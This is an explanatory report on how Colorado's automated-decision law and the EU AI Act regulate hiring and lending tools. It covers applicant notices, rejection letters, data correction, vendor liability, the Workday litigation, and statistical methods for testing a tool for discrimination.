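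The maker of a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in covered ADMT, and not if someone else builds it in without the maker's actual knowledge. A company that sells a general-purpose model and forbids its use in hiring may therefore owe the CV vendor no documents. The draft requires the vendor to get the documentation only "to the extent possible", and gives the example of an application built on other firms' language models. A vendor in the EU is in a stronger position, because its supplier must sign a written agreement that specifies the information the supplier will provide.

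### The notice before use

Before the tool materially influences a decision, the employer must give applicants a "clear and conspicuous" notice that it uses covered ADMT, with instructions for finding out more. A prominent public notice near the point where people apply is enough. For example, the employer could put this above the upload button on its careers page: "We use automated technology to help decide whom to interview. Follow this link for more information."

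The employer must make its notices reasonably accessible to people with disabilities or limited English. The draft rules also require notices in each language the employer ordinarily uses with the public.

Zweifel-Keegan compares this with California, whose rules on automated decisions start on the same day. A business there must explain in advance which categories of personal information affect the output, how it uses the output and how people can opt out, although some hiring tools are exempt from the opt-out. In Colorado, a company must tell applicants in advance only that it uses a tool, and they have no right to opt out.

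### The disclosure after a rejection

Most of the information that Colorado requires deployers to disclose goes to people who receive an adverse decision. Under section 6-1-1704, the deployer must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it within thirty days of the decision. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and provide a simple way to request more information. That information includes the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used, to the extent that the developer has given the deployer the necessary details.

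The Act does not mention reasons for the decision, but the draft rules require the employer to give specific ones. Citing "internal standards" is not enough, but citing an applicant's credit score and length of employment would be. If a reason rests on an inference about the person, the employer must identify the inference and the data behind it. If it rests on a score, the employer must disclose the score. An employer might argue that these requirements go beyond the Act, though the Act directs the attorney general to clarify what the disclosure must contain.

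The thirty days run from the decision, not from the day the employer fills the job. In the Denver example, the employer in effect rejects 570 people when it chooses the 30 CVs the recruiter will read. If hiring takes three months, the employer probably can't wait until the end to write to them. Each letter must also include that applicant's own score and reasons, so the employer can't send a standard rejection email unless the vendor's software fills in those details.

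Some employers and lenders already send a similar notice under federal law, for instance when they reject someone because of a background check. They can add the information Colorado requires about the tool and the person's rights to that notice instead of sending a second one. In the August draft's example, an employer uses a tool that draws on background check reports to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and sends the combined notice to the other 77.

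### A sample disclosure

Suppose the Denver employer rejects an applicant for a bookkeeping job on 8 March 2027 because the tool gave her CV a low score. The letter is due by 7 April and might read as follows, with invented details. (The Act's full section numbers begin with 6-1.)

| Sentence in the letter | Requirement it meets |
|---|---|
| "On 8 March 2027 we decided not to interview you for the bookkeeping job." | Describe the decision: section 1704(3)(a), draft rule 6.4(B)(1) |
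| "An automated system scored all 600 applications to choose a shortlist. Our recruiter read only the 30 with the highest scores, so nobody read yours." | Describe the purpose and role of the tool, and the role of any human reviewer: section 1704(3)(a), draft rule 6.4(B)(2) |
| "Your score was 41 out of 100, based on the work history and qualifications in your CV." | Disclose the score and the data behind it: draft rule 6.4(B)(6) |
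| "The main reasons for this score were a 14-month gap between jobs and the lack of a bookkeeping certificate." | Give the principal reasons: draft rule 6.4(B)(4) |
| "The system treated the gap as a sign that you might leave the job early." | Identify any inference and its basis: draft rule 6.4(B)(5) |
| "Follow this link for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of personal data it used." | Offer more information: section 1704(3)(b), draft rule 6.4(C) |
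| "You may ask for the personal data we used and have factual errors corrected." | Explain the right to correct data: sections 1704(3)(c) and 1705(1)(a)(I), draft rule 6.4(D)(1) |
| "You may also ask for a person to review the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable." | Explain the right to human review: sections 1704(3)(c) and 1705(1)(a)(II), draft rule 6.4(D)(1) |
| "You can make either request through the same link, or by post." | Provide a single process for all requests: draft rules 6.4(D)(2) and 7.2 |

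If the employer has both an email and a postal address for the applicant, the draft requires it to use both.

An employer could follow the words of the Act and still leave out the score, the reasons and the inference. The applicant would then learn little more than that a system had ranked her too low. The fuller letter gives her two leads. The tool missed her bookkeeping certificate because it was in the second column of her CV, and it marks down career breaks. Her letter alone can't show whether that penalty falls mainly on women, but a lawyer who found the same reason in twenty women's letters would know what to investigate.

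### Correcting errors and keeping records

The missing certificate is a factual error, so the applicant can have it corrected under section 6-1-1705. Colorado's general privacy law excludes job applicants, but the ADMT Act removes that exclusion for the right to correct data. The employer may ask her for a copy of the certificate. Under the August draft, the employer must correct its records and, if she asks for reconsideration, repeat the decision with the corrected data and send her the result. If the disputed data came from someone else and the employer has nothing to support it, her statement is enough to show that it is wrong.

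The right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so she can't demand that the employer change her score from 41 to 60. A corrected CV may produce a higher score when the tool processes it again, but correction will not help her with the career break, because the dates are accurate. To challenge the inference that she would leave early, she needs a human reviewer or a discrimination claim.

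A correction may also come too late. The applicant might receive the letter in early April and write back a week later, after the employer has hired someone. The August draft requires employers to suspend an adverse outcome "where possible" while they correct the data. That would help a tenant about to lose a lease more than an applicant for a single vacancy.

Section 6-1-1703 requires deployers to keep, for at least three years after each decision, the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied. These may include version numbers, logs of changes and notes on measures to reduce risks. A developer must keep each record for three years after creating it. If the vendor writes its documentation in January 2027 and the employer uses that version until December 2029, the vendor may discard its copy in January 2030, while the employer may need one until December 2032. An employer should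 therefore save its own copy instead of relying on a link to the vendor's website.

### Who pays if the tool discriminates

Compliance with the ADMT Act is no defence to a discrimination claim, so an employer can make every required disclosure and still lose the case. Under section 6-1-1707, a court must divide fault for a violation of Colorado's discrimination laws between the employer and the vendor according to how much each contributed to it.

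Suppose a court awards $100,000 to an applicant whom the tool marked down for a career break. The court finds the vendor 70% at fault for building in the penalty and the employer 30% at fault for never checking CVs ranked below the top 30. The vendor would owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may recover only the employer's share, because the Act does not make either company liable for the other's share unless existing law already does.

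The vendor is liable only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the employer used it in a way the vendor intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If an employer ranks warehouse applicants with a tool sold only for office jobs, the vendor is not liable under this section. Vendors therefore have a reason to list many unsuitable uses, but a warning in the manual will not protect a vendor whose salespeople promote the tool for warehouse jobs.

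Software contracts often require the customer to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues (an *indemnity*). The Act makes such a term void if it would protect either company from paying damages for its own part in unlawful discrimination. A vendor that met its documentation duties can still enforce an indemnity if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor had not intended, marketed or contracted for. Both companies may also buy insurance.

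The Act is less clear about clauses that cap the vendor's liability to the employer at, for instance, one year's fees. The ban covers terms that have "the effect of" an indemnity, which might include a cap, but the Act otherwise preserves ordinary commercial terms.

### Reasons to test without a duty of care

A vendor has a financial reason to find its own faults if it can't pass their cost on to its customers. Suppose a discrimination test costs $40,000, and losing a claim by a large group of applicants would cost the vendor $5 million. The test is worth its price if the resulting changes reduce the chance of losing such a claim by more than 0.8 percentage points. A vendor with hundreds of customers may well expect a reduction that large, since each customer's rejected applicants could sue.

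The employer also has a reason to test its hiring tool, because a court will compare its conduct with the vendor's. An employer that asked for test results, checked the tool on its own applicants and fixed the problems it found should look less at fault than one that relied on the vendor's marketing. But the Act does not define relative fault, and a company can be liable for disparate impact without being careless. Nobody yet knows how much credit a court will give for testing in such a case.

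The documentation duty, however, gives vendors a reason not to test, because they must disclose only "known" limitations and risks. If a vendor tests its tool, finds a gap between men and women and leaves it in place, it will probably have to tell every customer, whereas a vendor that never tests has no gap to report. Lawmakers could have closed this loophole by using the phrase "knows or reasonably should know" here, as they did for material updates.

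A vendor's decision to test may therefore depend on how likely it thinks a lawsuit is. The disclosure letters make a lawsuit more likely because they give the tool's reasons to people with a motive to challenge them. An employer would be wise to check whether the tool's treatment of career breaks affects men and women differently before it sends 570 letters, some of which give a career break as the reason.

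### Objections to the disclosure rules

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups raised concerns about the short time to prepare, and about possible conflicts with existing law, at the attorney general's hearing on 26 October. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, warned that companies might have two months or less to prepare once the rules were settled. Even a lender that already sends federal notices would have to draft the Colorado disclosure, build it into its loan systems and coordinate with other companies.

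The attorney general responded in a letter accompanying the October draft, promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objected that the promise was not binding and that the letter gave no examples of an egregious violation. He asked the department to write the policy into the rules if it could not grant more time. He also asked it to publish an estimate of compliance costs.

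The drafts also require deployers to name each source of personal data, including data brokers, schools and former employers. Crenshaw wanted to allow categories such as "public records" instead. He argued that the Act requires "types, categories, and sources", and that "categories" would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. This is not convincing, because "categories" here most naturally means categories of data. A data broker's name does not tell an applicant whether the broker supplied her address or her debts. She also needs the name to get an error fixed at its source, or the next employer may receive the same wrong record.

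Crenshaw had a better case on how far back a deployer must trace the data. The October draft presumes that a deployer knows where its vendor's information came from, including any earlier sources. If the deployer does not hold the data a person requests, it has fifteen days to list every third party that does, with the categories each holds and instructions for contacting them. The August draft contained neither provision. An employer that buys a CV tool has little power over a broker that supplies the vendor. Crenshaw proposed limiting the duty to direct sources and allowing forty-five days. Employers would have less to trace if the rules required vendors to supply the list.

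Businesses also objected to disclosing scores. Crenshaw warned that scores could help competitors and fraudsters work out how a model operates, and preferred to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. A single score reveals very little, but someone who submitted a hundred invented CVs could learn a lot from the rejections. The risk is probably greater for credit and fraud models than for hiring models. The Act protects trade secrets in the disclosure after a rejection, but section 6-1-1705, which covers requests for personal data, does not repeat that protection.

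The October draft kept the duty to disclose scores on request. It also confirmed that people can't demand corrections to their scores, but this was a small concession because the Act already excluded scores from the right to correct data.

Consumer groups pushed in the opposite direction, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the October hearing. The October draft had already moved towards more disclosure on tracing data than the August draft. A rule requiring vendors to share their test results would do more to expose discrimination. An applicant can use a data broker's name to correct her own file, but an employer needs figures for whole groups to see that the tool is rejecting too many women.

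## Does either law require testing for discrimination?

Neither the EU AI Act nor the ADMT Act requires an employer to count how many women its CV tool rejects. From 2 December 2027, the EU Act requires the tool's provider to look for bias in the tool's data, and probably in its scores too. In Colorado, the reasons to test come mostly from older discrimination law, which penalises an unjustified gap between groups but doesn't require anyone to measure it. A separate state law does require insurers to look for discrimination.

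### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the EU Act covers the data that a provider uses to train a high-risk system, to choose between versions of it, and to test the final one. The provider must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm people's health or safety, affect their fundamental rights, or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". It must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate such biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible.

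The maker of the CV tool might check how many CVs in its training data were written by women, and add more if the share were only 25%. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that this would help much. The team deliberately damaged the training data in seven research data sets, on subjects such as credit risk, reoffending and skin conditions. They removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group, relabelled some of the group's good outcomes as bad (*label bias*), and strengthened or weakened the features that reveal who belongs to the group (*proxies*). Then they measured how fairly each model treated people in undamaged data. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume, while wrong labels combined with proxies could do far more.

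In hiring, a label is wrong when a recruiter rejected a woman who would have done the job well. If past recruiters wrongly rejected 30 of 100 strong women, the training data record those 30 as failures, and the program can use career breaks to recognise similar applicants. Adding CVs from more women judged by the same recruiters would add more wrong labels. The experiments used artificially damaged data and no hiring records, so the effect in a real CV tool could be larger or smaller. Still, a provider that has only counted the men and women in its data has weak evidence that it complies with Article 10.

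Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law leaves it "completely undefined" how a provider should show that it has done enough.

### Data or scores?

Article 10, read narrowly, covers only data, not a system's outputs. Its title is "Data and data governance", and each of its duties concerns data sets. A provider could also argue that lawmakers mentioned outputs when they wanted to, as in Article 15, which requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if the CV tool retrains itself on each employer's new hires, the applicants it ranks low never get hired, and their absence from the new training data seems to confirm the low ranking.

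The wider reading is more convincing. A provider can't tell from the data alone whether a bias is likely to lead to discrimination, because that depends on how the model uses the data. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system and to identify risks to fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination. Annex IV also requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", which a provider couldn't supply without results for different groups.

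A duty to test the scores seems to follow from these provisions together, although it isn't explicit in any article. The provisions contain no metric, no limit on the size of a gap and no list of groups to compare. Testing against old hiring records has the same weakness here as in measuring accuracy, because a tool does better on the test if it copies past mistakes. Ceccon and colleagues avoided this by leaving their test data undamaged, but a company that has only old hiring records can't do the same.

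### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare groups, a provider has to know who belongs to each one. EU data protection law treats sex and age as ordinary personal data, so the maker of the CV tool needs no special permission to compare men with women. The law is much stricter about *special categories* of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Guessing applicants' ethnic origin from their surnames probably doesn't avoid these rules, because the guess is itself information about ethnic origin.

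Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows a company to use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out six conditions, all of which the company must meet:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
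- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound to confidentiality can see the data.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have worked.

The condition on other data means a provider should probably start with invented CVs, such as identical ones under French and North African names. These can show whether the tool reacts to a name, but not how it treats the schools, postcodes and careers of real applicants.

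The ban on sharing may cause more trouble, because the employer deals with the applicants while the provider has the model. An employer in Lyon that asks applicants about their ethnic origin can't pass the answers to the provider, so it would have to compare the groups' scores itself. On a strict reading, it can't show the answers to an outside auditor either. Because of the deletion rule, an employer that wants to repeat the test a year later may need to collect new data.

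### What the Omnibus changed

Before the Omnibus, this permission was in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems, as Orrick notes. The amendment moved it to Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the permission was extended because deployers' actions can also cause bias. It adds that the permission should be available early so that providers can prepare before their duties begin.

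In January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies recommended that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final text applies that standard to everyone. Article 2(7) confirms that the rest of data protection law still applies, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy.

Orrick also correctly notes that the amendment creates no obligation to look for bias. But this applies only to the companies to which the Omnibus extended the permission, such as the employer in Lyon. Providers of high-risk systems, such as the maker of the CV tool, must still look for bias under Article 10.

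### Colorado leaves testing to older laws

Colorado's ADMT Act does not require testing for discrimination, and the word "bias" does not appear in it. The 2024 Act's duty of care and annual check would have made testing hard to avoid.

An employer in Denver that skips testing can still lose a discrimination case. The Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act covers employers of any size. At employers with at least 15 staff, Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, sex, religion and national origin. Other federal laws protect disabled people and workers aged 40 and over. None of these laws requires an employer to test its software, but an employer that doesn't may not learn of a gap in outcomes between groups until the other side's statistician reports it in a lawsuit.

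### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known case of this kind, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued a vendor, the software company Workday, in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

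The federal court in San Francisco rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but it let Mobley pursue a disparate impact claim. It also had to decide whether applicants can sue a vendor that isn't the employer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court accepted Workday as a possible "agent" of the employers because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. Applicants suing under Colorado law may not need this argument, since the ADMT Act names developers as possible defendants.

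The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) records that four more plaintiffs, all over 40, joined Mobley. The order let other older applicants join the age claim. Workday had objected that applicants' situations differed too much. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that the tool's sorting and ranking amounted to one unified policy, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that in November 2025 Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination.

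Workday then argued that the federal age law gives job applicants no right to claim disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also allowed a claim that the software filters applicants by "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, according to People of Color in Tech (2026).

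The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September 2026 to let them represent classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

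The comparison between employers is weaker evidence than it seems. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, and that employers made more than 27 million offers. With roughly one offer for every 13 applications, rejection or silence is the usual result with or without AI. The people who joined the case are also people whom employers had turned down. A useful analysis would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants, both at employers with the feature and at employers without it.

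Nobody can make that comparison for age without age data. For now, the missing data help Workday, since the plaintiffs have to prove their case. But they would also make it hard for a vendor to prove that its tool treats older people fairly. In a statement reported by The American Bazaar, Workday said that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". If a vendor relies on such tests in court, the other side will probably ask for the results.

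### The federal retreat

Federal agencies have meanwhile stopped pursuing this kind of claim. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing the effects of hiring algorithms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

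Trump's order binds agencies but not courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress can remove it. Twenty-three days after Trump signed the order, Judge Lin allowed the age claim against Workday to expand.

The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley, but even before the order it had not brought a case of its own against an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The order therefore removed little EEOC enforcement in this area. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, Fisher Phillips expects fewer federal cases and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs.

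Private plaintiffs must pay for lawyers and statisticians, which makes a vendor with thousands of customers a more attractive target than a single employer in Denver. After the retreat, the case for testing has therefore weakened most for smaller employers. A large vendor would be unwise to test less, because a later administration could reverse the order.

### Insurers have to look

Colorado treats insurance differently. A 2021 statute, section 10-3-1104.9, bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through outside consumer data, such as credit histories or shopping habits, or through models that use such data. The ban covers race, sex, religion, disability, sexual orientation and several other traits, but not age.

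Colorado insurers must have a risk management framework reasonably designed to determine, as far as practicable, whether their models discriminate unfairly. They must report the results to the insurance commissioner, and an officer must attest to the framework. The commissioner is introducing these duties by type of insurance. Regulation 10-1-1 has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and was extended to private car insurers and health benefit plans in October 2025. It requires them to document their testing, including the method, the results and what they did in response, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

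The commissioner's staff proposed a specific testing method for life insurers in a draft regulation in September 2023, but had not adopted it when they extended Regulation 10-1-1 two years later. Life insurers rarely know an applicant's race, so the draft would have them estimate it from first names, surnames and addresses. They would then compare approval rates and prices between groups, allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in price, would lead to a second test to find which outside data were responsible.

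The ADMT Act leaves this system in place and only adds a power for the commissioner to make rules on what insurers tell consumers. As a result, a life insurer in Denver must look for racial discrimination in the model that prices its policies, but no Colorado law requires it to do the same for the tool that screens its job applicants.

### What question does a test have to answer?

In both the EU and the US, an employer can defend a rule that causes a gap between groups, but the defences differ.

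Under EU law, if an apparently neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", the employer must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Under Title VII, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes the gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Under the federal age law, employers need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

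Suppose the employer defends the penalty for career breaks by saying that people who have taken a break tend to leave early. In Lyon, it would have to show that this is true and that no less harmful method would keep staff. In Denver, the applicant would have to identify a less harmful method. The defense would probably fail in both places because, according to the figures in the provider's risk file, the tool worked better without the penalty.

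A test therefore needs to count rejections, identify which input causes the gap, and check whether the tool works as well without that input. Colorado's insurance law uses a slightly different standard, under which a disproportionately negative outcome is unfair only if it exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice, such as the cost of claims.

The groups to compare also depend on the decision. EU directives forbid indirect discrimination by ethnic origin or sex in both employment and lending, but by age, disability, religion or sexual orientation only in employment and training. A bank's credit model that gives young adults lower scores may therefore not violate any EU directive, although national law may forbid it. The model's provider should still examine the effect, because Article 10 also covers harm to fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental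 Rights forbids age discrimination.

### Who has to test

| Who | What | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system, EU | Examine data sets for bias and correct it | Express: Article 10, from 2 December 2027 |
| Provider of a high-risk system, EU | Compare the system's results between groups | Implied: Articles 9 and 10, Annex IV |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, EU | Test for bias | Absent, but Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data |
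| Developer or deployer, Colorado | Test for discrimination | Absent from the ADMT Act; prudent because of discrimination law |
| Life, private car and health insurers, Colorado | Check whether models that use outside data discriminate unfairly | Express, but the insurer chooses the method |
| Life insurers, Colorado | Compare approvals and prices by estimated race | Proposed in the 2023 draft |

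## How is a discrimination test done, and what does it show?

The simplest discrimination test compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome. Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply to a Denver employer, and its CV tool picks 80 of the women (20%) and 180 of the men (30%) for interview. The selection-rate ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, so women were picked at two thirds the rate of men. This ratio alone doesn't show that the tool discriminates, because chance or a difference in the jobs that men and women applied for could also produce it. Most of the work in a test goes into checking such explanations.

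### The four-fifths guideline and chance

American testers usually compare the ratio with 0.8, a benchmark that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The Denver tool fails this check. Under the same rule, a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

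The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so testers add a significance test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a common one, the two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates for men and women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of male and female applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants. In Denver, p is 260/1,000, or 0.26, and z is 0.10/0.0283, or about 3.5. If the tool's choices were unrelated to sex, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about four times in 10,000. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when z is 1.96 or more in either direction, which happens by chance about 5% of the time.

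The table compares this employer with one that has a tenth as many applicants, and with a much larger one that has a narrower gap.

| Women selected | Men selected | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 400 (20%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 0.67 | 3.5 |
| 8 of 40 (20%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| 1,020 of 4,000 (25.5%) | 1,800 of 6,000 (30%) | 0.85 | 4.9 |

At the small employer, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. If a tool gave every applicant the same 26% probability of selection, women's selection rate would still fall below four-fifths of men's about a quarter of the time at the small employer, but only about 2% of the time at the employer with 1,000 applicants. The very large employer passes the guideline, although chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one found there. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early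 study of the guideline, found that it could cause large errors of both kinds, flagging gaps that are due to chance and missing real ones.

A significance test will flag a gap too small to matter if there are enough applicants, and will miss a serious gap if there are too few. Raghavan and Kim report in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that American courts consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance, but have no fixed rule for combining them.

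### One gap, two roles

Now suppose the Denver employer was filling two kinds of job.

| | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Role A | 30 of 300 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Role B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Both roles | 80 of 400 (20%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |

The tool selected women as often as men for role A and more often for role B. The overall gap arises because three quarters of the women applied for role A, where few people of either sex got an interview, while two thirds of the men applied for role B. If women had applied for the two roles in the same proportions as men, and the selection rates for each role had not changed, about 37% of women would have got an interview. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

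Splitting the results by role shows that the overall gap does not come from the tool selecting women less often than men for the same role. It does not establish that the tool favours women for role B, because z for that role is only 1.8.

Whether role is a legitimate control depends on how applicants came to apply for each role. If they chose freely from a public list of vacancies, comparing applicants within the same role is reasonable. But if the employer's software suggested a vacancy to each visitor to the careers page and steered women towards role A, the steering would be the discriminatory practice, and controlling for role would hide it. The same problem arises with any control that the employer influenced, such as a past performance rating from a biased manager. A tester should show the figures both with and without the control, and explain how applicants came to be in each category.

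Pooling results across positions can also hide adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues obtained 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022 that were processed by pymetrics, a vendor whose models score applicants on how they play online games. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which would not usually raise concern. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even though pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model. Those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as the group it recommended most often, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

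A single ratio for all of a vendor's customers shows very little about discrimination. An employer should ask the vendor for results by position and the number of applicants each result is based on.

### The cut-off changes the answer

Most tools produce a score, and the employer sets the cut-off for passing. Suppose women's scores average 50 and men's 55, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. With a cut-off of 40, about 75% of women and 84% of men pass, a ratio of 0.89. With a cut-off of 70, about 9% of women and 16% of men pass, a ratio of 0.57. With the same applicants, the tool would meet the guideline at an employer using the first cut-off but not at one using the second. A vendor that knows only the scores can't predict a customer's result, but it can report the ratio at several cut-offs.

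A ratio also makes gaps look worse when few people succeed. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer fails the four-fifths guideline with a gap of half a percentage point, while the second passes with a gap of 17 percentage points. If Black applicants were hired at the same rate as white applicants, five more of every 1,000 would get jobs at the first employer and 170 more at the second. Counting rejections instead of hires makes the second gap obvious, since that employer rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants.

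### Equal error rates or equal scores?

None of these figures reflects who would have been good at the job. Suppose 80 of the 100 women who applied for role B were strong applicants, and the tool picked 50 of them and no weaker women. Of the 400 men, 160 were strong, and the tool picked 128 of them plus 32 weaker men. Women had the higher selection rate (50% against 40%), but a strong woman had only a 62.5% chance of being picked, against 80% for a strong man.

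To measure this, let Y = 1 mean that an applicant really is strong and D = 1 that the tool selects them. Error rates are equal between two groups, a and b, when both of these hold:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, group a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, group b)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, group a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, group b)

The equation with Y = 1 requires equal *true positive rates* (recall), meaning that strong applicants succeed equally often in both groups. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the gap between two groups' true positive rates the equal opportunity difference. In the provider's risk file, the gap between people with and without career breaks was 20 percentage points before the fix and 4 afterwards. The equation with Y = 0 requires equal *false positive rates*, meaning that weak applicants also succeed equally often in both groups.

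*Calibration* concerns what a score means. If S is the score, a tool is calibrated between the groups when, for every value s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group b)

A score of 70 should then mean the same chance of success for a woman as for a man. Both properties sound like basic fairness, but a tool generally can't have both when the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people for whom Y = 1.

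A bank's credit tool can have equal error rates for two groups and still not be calibrated, meaning that the same score goes with a different risk of default in each group. Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people apply for loans, and 900 of the older and 800 of the younger would repay. The tool has only two scores, approve and refuse. In both groups, it approves 90% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, so its error rates are equal. It therefore approves 810 older applicants who would repay and 30 who wouldn't, and 720 younger applicants who would repay and 60 who wouldn't. Of the people it approves, 3.6% of the older and 7.7% of the younger will default.

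The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. With base rate b, true positive rate T and false positive rate F, the share of approved people who repay is:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1) = Tb / [Tb + F(1 − b)]

If T and F are the same for both groups but b differs, this share must also differ, unless F is zero. The bank could bring younger borrowers' default rate down to 3.6% by setting them a stricter cut-off, but it would then refuse more young people who would have repaid. Real lenders can't avoid this conflict because they have neither equal base rates nor perfect prediction.

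*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found a related conflict in about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender. The lender's model, which did not use race or sex, overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk for Black borrowers, so men and Black borrowers got relatively favourable prices. Adding race and sex to the model would have corrected its calibration, but it would also have meant treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

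Neither the EU AI Act nor Colorado's ADMT Act specifies which of these measures to use. For a hiring tool, the true positive rate is usually more useful, because the main harm is to good applicants who never get an interview. Calibration matters more when a score sets a price, because a miscalibrated score makes one group pay more than its actual risk justifies.

### When the outcome records are biased

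Every measure that uses Y depends on someone's judgment of who is strong. In the earlier example, past recruiters wrongly rejected 30 of 100 strong women. A tool that learned from their records might select 49 of the other 70 but only 5 of those 30. A tester using the same records would report a true positive rate of 70%, when the real rate is 54%. If the rate for men is really 70%, the test shows equal rates and misses a gap of 16 points. Selection rates are worth reporting too, because they don't use Y and so avoid this problem. It also helps to have a panel judge the CVs afresh without seeing names.

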